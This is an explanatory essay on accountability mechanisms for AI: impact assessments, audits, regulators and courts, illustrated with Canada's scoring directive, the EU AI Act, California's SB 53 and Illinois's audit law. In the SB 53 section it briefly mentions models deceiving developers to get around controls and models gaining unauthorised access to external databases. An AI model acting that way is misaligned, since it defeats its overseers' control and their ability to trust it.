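# Accountability mechanisms for AI: impact assessments, audits, regulators and the law

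## What it means to hold someone to account for an AI system

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank job applicants, set credit limits, pick out welfare claims for investigation and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A much smaller group of companies builds general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, and many other firms put those models into their own products. AI accountability is the effort to make all these organisations answer for what their systems do. The organisation that builds a system is its developer, and the one that uses it is its deployer; a company can be both. Most proposals for holding them to account rely on one or more of four mechanisms: the organisation assesses its own system in writing, an outside auditor examines it, a public regulator gets the power to refuse or withdraw it, or people who suffer harm go to court.

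### An actor and a forum

Much of this literature borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he wanted a way to check whether European Union officials and agencies were answerable to anyone. People used the word "accountability" for openness, responsiveness and good government in general, which made it too vague for this purpose, so Bovens narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional body or a single journalist.

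In this model, account-giving has three stages: information, then questioning and judgement, then consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, divides the stages this way, while Bovens grouped judgement and consequences together. For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely handing over information because consequences are possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. The consequences need not be fines. Many ombudsmen secure redress without any formal power to punish, and a forum's veto over a decision also counts.

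Several practices treated as accountability in AI fall short of it. A company that publishes a safety report on its model has been open, but no particular body can demand an answer from it. Consulting community groups before building a system is valuable, but it is participation rather than accountability. Logs and test records contribute to accountability only to the extent that they help someone give an account to a forum, as *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out about record-keeping for AI.

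*A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that accountability needs more than two parties. A regulator that depends on companies for information and goodwill tends to adopt their view of the problem, so the public needs some power over the regulator too, mainly through the courts, as it has with environmental impact assessments. Bovens's scheme allows for this, because a regulator can itself be an actor accountable to a court or a parliament. Adding the public still matters in practice, because a law can set up a regulator without giving the people harmed by a system any way to challenge the regulator's decisions.

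### Where AI strains each stage

The forum has to identify the right actor before it can get an explanation. Bovens called this the problem of many hands, and was thinking of decisions that pass through many officials in one ministry. In AI, the work is often split between companies. One firm trains a model, another builds it into a service, and a third may add further processing before anything reaches the customer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how each firm usually takes responsibility only for the component it controls. Knowledge about risks also fails to pass down the chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers probably keep what they know about risks confidential, may not realise that they have created one, or may each supply a sound part of a combination that fails only in use.

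Testing has the same gap. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They compare this with aerospace, which has audited how components work together since the 1960s.

The information stage is hard even when the right actor is being held to account. Outsiders usually have black-box access, which means they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access would show them the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable models, reports that developers who give assessors access tend to do so under private contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication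 of the findings. Even with white-box access, nobody can simply read from billions of weights why a model ranked one applicant above another.

Developers may also prefer not to know what harm their systems could cause. A company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about or could have foreseen, and Metcalf and colleagues argue that this rewards ignorance. Liability for foreseeable dangers ought to reduce that incentive, but an outsider has to prove what was foreseeable, often from the company's own records, which won't include results from tests it never ran.

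A forum can pass judgement only if it can identify a fault and someone responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in 1996 that computers would erode this ability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates her argument for machine learning. Besides the problem of many hands, the barriers are the habits of treating bugs as unavoidable and blaming the computer, and an industry that owns its software while disclaiming liability for it. Each gives an organisation a way to answer the forum without accepting responsibility.

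Consequences often depend on somebody complaining, and the people affected often do not know they have anything to complain about. A rejected job applicant may get the same short email whether a manager or a program read the CV. Amsterdam, Helsinki and Ontario have set up public registers of the algorithms their governments use, so that residents can find out about them. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, drew on more than 40 policies from over 20 governments and found that most countries had yet to put resources into making the public aware of such systems.

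People who do find out that an AI system harmed them may still have no way to hold anyone to account. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in a case involving facial recognition, could sue in 2021 because the arrest injured him personally. Metcalf and colleagues read US law as offering no comparable way to challenge the skewed training data that makes such arrests more likely for a whole group.

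### Evaluations, assessments and audits

People use the word "audit" for almost any check on an AI system, which makes the proposals hard to compare. An evaluation is a test that measures how a model or system behaves, such as how often it makes errors or how well it can help with a cyberattack. An impact assessment is a written account of whom a system may harm and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation usually writes it itself, before the system is used. An audit checks whether a system or an organisation meets a stated standard and reports the result.

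*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits from impact assessments by what they produce. An audit must reach a determination that others can act on, such as pass or fail, while an impact assessment produces an open-ended list of risks. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues work with BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits. But when Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on auditing whole AI systems, they found that nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an audit rather than applying an existing method. They also found large gaps between AI auditing and what other industries expect of an audit, including the use of independent outside auditors.

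Conformity assessment is a term from product safety. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines it as any demonstration that something meets specified requirements. In the EU AI Act, it has a narrower meaning, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. High-risk systems include those for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit or policing, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. The procedure comes from the CE marking system used for toys and electronics. Under that system, the manufacturer declares that the product complies, keeps the technical file and accepts legal responsibility. For riskier products, a notified body, a private organisation authorised by an EU state, must check the claim. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, compared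 the draft Act with an American bill on impact assessments. They concluded that developers would have to track much the same things under both, but found less attention to the interests of affected communities in the EU text.

Who checks an AI system matters as much as what they check, but sources label the checkers differently. If a developer hires a consultant to examine its product, the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls this a first-party check, as it would if the developer's own staff did it, provided the consultant works under the developer's control. A second party in that vocabulary is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the same consultant a second-party auditor and keeps "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that others would call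 it a third-party audit, and their own example of one is a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged the assessor.

In the broad usage, a third-party auditor is any auditor outside the organisation, even one that the organisation chose and pays. This usage has the advantage of leaving the auditor's independence as a question to investigate in each case, whereas the narrow usage makes independence part of the definition. Some proposals would have governments designate or license private assessors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

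Accountability mechanisms also differ in timing. A check before use can prevent harm, while redress afterwards can repair it, and the prospect of paying may deter further harm. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act provides for both assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market and monitoring afterwards. Bovens saw accountability as retrospective and would have classed a plain order or prohibition as control. A licensing decision falls somewhere between accountability and control. If the developer must justify its design choices to an authority that can question them and refuse approval, all three stages of accountability are present, but earlier than usual.

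### One hypothetical hiring tool, four routes

In a hypothetical case, a software company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose language model that it rents from a larger developer, and sells the tool to a hotel chain. The chain gets 1,000 applications for reception jobs, 600 from men and 400 from women. The tool scores every CV and passes the highest-scoring to a human recruiter, including 180 of the men (30%) and 84 of the women (21%). The women's rate divided by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is suspect. The tool would have had to pass 12 more women to reach that threshold. Nobody intended the gap, and the ratio alone cannot show whether the tool picks good receptionists or why it passes men at a higher rate.

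Under self-assessment, staff at the software company or the hotel chain record before launch whom the tool might harm and what they will do about it. They know the system best and can fix it most cheaply. But they also choose which questions to take seriously, and if the company keeps the document to itself, no forum sees it. In some schemes the answers have consequences. Canada's federal government, for example, uses them to set how much scrutiny a system gets.

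An independent auditor would compute the 0.70, or check the company's own computation. Lam and colleagues prefer checking, arguing that auditors who run the tests themselves lack the distance to judge them, though they concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. The consequences of an audit depend on the law that requires it. New York City requires the employer to commission a bias audit and publish the results. Groves (2024) points out in *Code & conduct* that the city does not require the employer to correct or abandon a biased tool, so the hotel chain could publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool.

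A regulator with the power to refuse approval would step in before the first sale. It could ask the software company for results broken down by sex and for evidence that high scores predict good work, and keep the tool off the market until it was satisfied with the answers. If complaints arrived later, it could order the tool withdrawn. Of the four routes, only this one requires the developer to get permission before going ahead, and it depends on the regulator having enough staff who can judge the answers.

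A court gets involved last, after a rejected applicant sues. US discrimination law lets her base her case on the unequal outcome without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, and a judge can order the companies to hand over documents that no journalist could get. If she wins, she may get compensation, and the court may order the hotel chain to change how it hires. But she has to learn that the tool exists, afford a lawyer and work out whether to sue the hotel chain, the software company or the developer of the underlying model. A lawsuit is also the only one of the four routes that addresses her individual claim rather than counting her as one of 400 women in a statistic.

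The routes support one another, but sometimes they obstruct one another. A published audit gives the applicant her evidence, which Metcalf and colleagues count among the main reasons to make documentation compulsory. But because the ratio could be used as evidence against the hotel chain, a cautious lawyer might advise the chain not to calculate it at all.

### From COMPAS to the laws of 2026

Much of the modern argument goes back to May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both were right about their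 figures, and no forum was responsible for deciding which measure of fairness should count. That July the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS, with warnings attached, although Northpointe kept secret how it weighted the factors in the score.

Legislation followed slowly. In 2019 Canada issued its directive on automated decisions by federal agencies, and members of the US Congress introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act. That bill failed, as did a stronger version in 2022. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. New York City's council passed its hiring law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023.

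By then attention had widened from systems that make decisions about individuals to the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such companies, starting in 2028.

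Supporters of the four routes and critics who think all of them do too little or cost too much disagree mainly over five questions of fact. Do organisations comply when they themselves decide whether a rule covers them? Are the available tests good enough for the uses laws require? Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it? Do regulators keep their powers, staff and political support long enough to be effective? And do any of the four routes change what companies do, or help the people harmed by their systems?

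## The case for self-assessment with a public record

Supporters of self-assessment argue that it can happen early enough to catch problems before they are hard to fix. A hiring tool is easiest to change while its developer is still choosing the training data and deciding what the score should predict, but hardly anyone outside the company knows about the tool at that stage. Auditors and judges usually arrive later, after customers have built their recruitment around it. If anyone is going to check early whether the tool will pass over women, it has to be the people building or buying it.

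Supporters also value the public record. If an organization must publish whom its system may harm, what it tested and why it went ahead, a journalist, a legislator or a rejected applicant's lawyer can use that information, even if the assessment itself was mediocre.

### The environmental model

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to US public agencies, which were adopting predictive policing software and teacher-rating models with little duty to disclose them. The paper borrowed its procedure from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes a step that may significantly affect the environment, such as approving a highway. The agency may still choose a harmful project once it has assessed the effects, but opponents can ask a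 court to halt work until it repairs an inadequate statement.

Reisman and colleagues make modest claims for this model. They accept that environmental impact statements have not solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about scientifically difficult projects.

In their version for algorithms, an agency first publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system". It then discloses each system it uses or wants to use, assesses each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how outside researchers will get access. The public comments on all this. Anyone who thinks the agency hid a system or ignored a serious problem can go to an oversight body and, if the agency still refuses to act, to court. The agency repeats the process regularly, perhaps every two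 years.

The definition comes first because a bad one can undermine every later step. A definition that is too broad would make an agency assess the spell-checker in its word processor, while one that is too narrow would exempt the software that allocates school places. Reisman and colleagues would require even an agency that believes it has no such systems to publish its definition, so that the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable.

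They want all of this to happen before the agency commits itself. Their example is New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the police department for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After reporters exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. An assessment before deployment might have led the city to reject the system, or to deal with the objections without losing trust.

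An agency also has the most leverage over a vendor before signing a contract. Reisman and colleagues doubt that trade secrecy can reasonably cover a system's existence or purpose, and they propose that agencies require vendors to waive secrecy over test results and evidence of unequal impact. Even if a vendor refuses outside review, the agency learns something useful from the refusal.

The proposal relies on self-assessment much less than its name suggests. The agency's written assessment is one of five elements, and the other four (notice, public comment, outside research and a right of challenge) are meant to let other people contest it. According to the proposal, agencies could treat the assessment as a checkbox if there were no oversight. The proposal contrasts its scheme with the data protection impact assessment in EU privacy law, which also binds private companies but requires neither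 publication nor review by researchers. Lawmakers who later adopted impact assessments mostly kept the written assessment but were more selective about the other four elements.

### What a company can be relied on to write

Reisman and colleagues wrote about public agencies, which already owe the public explanations. Private companies are a harder case. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst asked what would happen if the law required companies to carry out impact assessments too.

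Selbst thinks impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, its creators have the expertise to estimate them but too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to get the information. He argues that algorithmic harm meets all these conditions. Regulators can't yet write detailed rules about design choices because they don't know which choices cause which harms, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

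In this view, an assessment is meant to make developers think methodically about social effects before launch, while problems are still easy to fix. It is also meant to record what developers decided and why, which can help outsiders hold them to account and help lawmakers write better rules later.

Both aims depend on people who have reasons to do the job badly. The regulator needs the company's knowledge, so the company will inevitably have discretion in practice over what it examines and how thoroughly. Its lawyers want to avoid liability and its managers want to make a profit. Selbst expects those pressures to make early reflection difficult to achieve, at least in the short term.

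Selbst is more hopeful about the documents, because they can be useful even if not every company complies fully. If 100 companies file assessments and 60 of them are perfunctory, a regulator can still learn from the other 40 what competent developers test for. He also thinks the habit of documentation could spread through the industry and reduce the need for enforcement, particularly if regulators ask for information at points where engineers already pause and in forms they already use.

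The argument about documents holds for policy learning, because a legislator can learn from a sample. It is weaker for someone harmed by one of the 60 careless companies, such as a rejected applicant, who needs the document about the tool that rejected her.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada made assessments compulsory for federal departments in 2019, through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. (The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration.) Departments had to comply from April 2020. Canada's main change to the 2018 proposal was to turn the assessment into a score that determines what the department must do next.

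The directive covers more than AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 institutions and covers any system that replaces or assists human judgement in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide lists résumé-screening tools as an example, so a federal department that used the hotel chain's hiring tool would have to assess it. The directive doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It also exempts systems that predate April 2020, unless a department significantly modifies them.

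A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result can still shape the system, and again before launch, to check the answers against what the team built. It must publish the final results on the government's open data portal in English and French.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. They cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, the impact on people and the data. The questions on impact and data account for 107 of the points. The total scored is the raw impact score.

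Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, and these are worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. It then divides the final score by 169, and the percentage places the system in one of four levels.

The table sets out some of the main duties at each level under the 2023 version of the directive.

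| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
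| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the preceding November, proposed extending notice to Level I and having an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the two lowest levels. It also proposed that departments record complaints and when staff overrode a system. But it dropped the duty to release custom source code, which would have made the public record less complete in that respect.

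A hypothetical department builds a system to recommend which benefit applications to refuse. Its answers score 56 of the 107 points for impact and data and 34 of the 62 points in the other risk areas. The raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. At this level, the 2023 duties require a human to make the final decision and the deputy head to approve the system.

Now suppose the department scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80% line. Deducting 15% from 90 leaves 76.5, or 45%. The system drops to Level II, where it may make decisions alone and doesn't need the deputy head's approval. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. A single point can therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision, and the team that fills in the form benefits from getting that point.

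The scoring has other weaknesses. Consultation was central to the 2018 proposal, but it is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department can earn the full deduction without scoring any of them. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is strict for the mitigation questions, where an unknown answer earns no credit. But on the risk questions, a team that hasn't found out whether its system could cause a given harm gets a lower risk score than a team that has checked and found that it could.

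Canada's main protection against departments scoring their own systems too leniently is expert review. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers begin by checking the questionnaire against the supporting documents. If a discrepancy calls for an updated assessment, they go no further until the department has dealt with it. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system launches. But the department chooses the reviewers, who don't have to reproduce the system's outputs. And if the department scores a system at Level I, there is no peer review, even though that is where an understated score would do the most to reduce the department's duties.

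People can still learn things from a published assessment that they wouldn't otherwise know. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a machine-learning tool that sorts employment insurance work, the department reported a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, and the tool was rated Level I, with no expert review and no notice to claimants. Yet anyone can read in the 20-page document that officers go ahead with a recalculation if a claimant asks about their file. That is useful to claimants, although those who have had no notice of the tool have little reason to look for the document.

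According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials also drew on published assessments to build the first version of a federal AI register, which researchers have since studied. This is roughly the second benefit that Selbst predicted. Officials had to use answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests as well, which suggests that the assessments alone didn't give them enough information.

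If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board can use any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows. The department therefore answers to another part of the same government. Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision about them, but the directive gives the public no procedure for challenging an inadequate assessment.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU chose a written assessment without a score. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure are exempt.

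Hiring is a high-risk use under the Act, but the hotel chain wouldn't have to do such an assessment, because it is a private company that doesn't provide a public service. A municipal employment office using the same tool would have to do one. In 2024 Colorado adopted a broader assessment requirement that covered private employers, but later dropped it.

The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, using information the provider must supply. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. If any of this changes, the deployer must update the assessment. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider,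 which saves work but weakens the argument that each deployer knows its own circumstances best.

The results go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under the Act, on a template that the EU's AI Office must draft. This is only a notification, so the authority doesn't have to approve anything. EU privacy law is stricter, since an organisation that finds a high remaining risk to personal data must consult the data protection authority before it goes ahead.

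The public sees less than the authority does. Public bodies must put a summary of their findings in an EU database, though entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Banks and insurers have no equivalent duty to publish. Someone refused credit by a bank can't simply look up what the bank wrote about the risks of its scoring system, so this part of the Act involves self-assessment without much of a public record.

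The sanctions are also uncertain. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain listed duties. The list includes the general duties of deployers but not Article 27, so the penalty for breaching Article 27 depends on what each member state enacts. The duty is still untested in practice, because the EU postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2027. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that providers may rush systems to market before then to avoid the rules.

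### Safety frameworks for frontier models

Governments depend even more on what companies tell them about the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a new frontier model, whereas a department that buys a benefits system knows what it wants the system to do. The developer may also be the only organisation that has tested the model.

California's SB 53 follows an approach its supporters call "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma behind it. Lawmakers who write detailed rules now may lock in measures that don't work, but serious harm may come while they wait for better evidence. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives government bodies a role in checking what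 they say. Much of the purpose is to generate evidence for later laws, as with Selbst's second aim.

The report is a sympathetic source. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 California policy report that first set out the approach, and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents.

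SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover how the company will reduce such risks, protect its unreleased model weights, use outside assessors and manage the risks of models it runs only internally. With each new frontier model, the company publishes a report summarising its risk assessments and outsiders' part in them.

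SB 53 leaves a developer with more discretion than a Canadian department has. In Canada the government writes the questions and sets the thresholds, while under SB 53 the company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. It can change them later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, though Illinois added that requirement in its own version.

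The law gives the company reasons to be careful about what it publishes. Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation, and so is failing to follow the framework. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers from retaliation, and they are often the only people who can compare the published framework with what the company does. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold and trivial for the biggest developers.

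Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports aren't public, but the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Under this definition, a developer might not have to report such an intrusion if nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive the company, even though a government trying to gather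 evidence would most want to learn from near misses like these.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same model from January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers and that fines would reach $1 million for a first violation.

An early public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied any breach. According to Fortune, the company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined such capability with long-range autonomy.

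The dispute supports both sides of the argument about self-assessment. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no commitment to hold OpenAI to. But OpenAI had written the commitment itself, so it could answer the allegation by explaining what it had meant. Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so the group could publicise the alleged breach but could not make OpenAI defend its interpretation in court.

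## The case for independent audit

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had to work from what OpenAI had published. An independent auditor with access to the company's records could have checked how staff interpreted the safety framework before the launch, whether anyone objected to releasing the model without the extra safeguards, and whether OpenAI settled on its interpretation before or after the accusation.

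A company has reasons to describe its own AI system favourably, and outsiders usually can't tell when it has done so. An independent auditor can compare the description with the evidence and, at least in principle, loses nothing if they don't match.

Outsiders can also catch what public bodies miss. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it made more errors for some demographic groups, so it overlooked that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Raji and colleagues credit *Gender Shades*, an audit by the advocacy group Algorithmic Justice League, with prompting NIST to start measuring these differences.

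Supporters also argue that private auditors can build up skills faster than a ministry. A private firm can recruit a specialist in weeks and pay a market salary, while a public agency usually needs a budget first. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would have gained 75 new posts under the 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but the bill failed. Private assurance has started to adapt. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the growth of this market.

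The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because private auditors have to recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else, and many of those experts work for the developers. Governments also need enough expertise of their own to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

### What older audit systems have in common

Raji and colleagues looked at how audits work in US finance, environmental protection, transport, telecommunications and health care. They found that "audit" covers very different arrangements, which vary in five main ways:

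- who gets audited, and on which questions
- how independent the auditor is, which depends on who selects and pays the auditor and whether auditors have to rotate
- what access the auditor has, and what protection against retaliation or lawsuits
- which methods and qualifications the rules require
- what anyone has to do with the results, such as publish them

Nearly all the systems surveyed had specific standards. A farm that wants an organic label, for example, has to meet a federal definition of organic. Third-party systems varied more in who does the checking. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private parties check children's toys, and this choice usually determines whether the organisation being audited pays the auditor. Public agencies tend to have too few inspectors to visit everyone, so they are more likely to act on complaints or signs of risk. A privately paid system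 can cover a whole industry, but its auditors then depend on that industry for their fees.

Two AI cases show what can go wrong when an audit's design neglects one of these features. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product but controlled publication, and conflicting accounts of the findings followed. Clearview AI advertised its facial recognition as 100% accurate for all demographic groups under a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. The company used this narrow result to promote the whole product, though it did not cover how the company had collected its photographs of faces, which was the subject of several legal actions.

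Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to achieve accountability, and that policymakers need to work on the institutions around them. They also point out that journalists, academics and campaigners made many of the most striking discoveries about biased algorithms. These outsiders had no contract with the companies, and by convention their work doesn't count as an audit. Laws that give access only to auditors hired by developers won't make it easier for outsiders to repeat such work.

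### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from private regulators. The government would set the outcome it wants and license organisations that show they can achieve it. These private regulators would write the detailed requirements, compete for clients and risk losing their licences if the results were poor.

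Hadfield and Clark wanted to avoid two problems. Legislators and officials often lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. In their scheme, elected governments still set the aims, and competition is supposed to produce better ways to achieve them.

A legislature might require that no hiring tool produce an impact ratio below 0.80 unless the developer can justify the gap. One licensed regulator might test tools on invented CVs before sale, and another might demand monthly figures from every employer. The software company in the hotel example would choose a regulator, pay it and follow its rules. If tools under one regulator kept producing ratios like the hotel chain's 0.70, the government could withdraw that regulator's licence.

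Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. The risk of losing its licence is meant to deter a regulator from being lenient, but this only works if bad results become visible. With hiring tools, they would show up within a few months of applications. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a careless regulator has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After ten years there is about a 60% chance that no catastrophe has happened, in which case the careless regulator's record looks as good as a careful one's. For the most capable models, the government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which requires the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

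### Promises, registers and the Illinois mandate

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to outside audits that no law required. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

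Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by commissioning a thorough examination of everything that might go wrong with its models, or by asking a firm that helped design its controls to review two of those controls.

Two California measures address who may audit. SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, so they would need another reason to do so, such as pressure from customers or insurers. A 2025 version of the bill offered certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits, which would have been a strong incentive but also a large concession to them.

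Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California was among dozens of governments that wanted AI audits to be mandatory rather than voluntary, while its lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. Another California proposal, the Assure Act, followed in December.

Illinois began by requiring audits. Under its law, SB 315, an auditor will check each year from 2028 whether each large frontier developer has followed its own safety framework.

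This lets audits begin before the state has settled disputed questions about which safeguards work, and it gives auditors something definite to check. A report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation, notes that assessments against defined standards can be particularly effective in prompting action, such as required repairs or a ban on sale (CDT, 2025).

But the company chooses the standard it is audited against. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and to delay release if the score passes a stated threshold. It misses a test, and the auditor reports a deviation. A competitor promises only "appropriate testing", does very little and gets a clean report. This gives the cautious developer a reason to make vaguer promises when it next revises its framework. The auditor would also have to deal with any ambiguity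 in the text, including the kind that OpenAI relied on in its answer to the Midas Project.

Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. If a company redacts the most serious finding as a trade secret, officials may not be able to check whether that was justified.

### The FRONTIER Act's two examinations

The most detailed American design is a federal bill from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. That draft was much broader, and one subtitle combined transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. The July bill has no section protecting whistleblowers.

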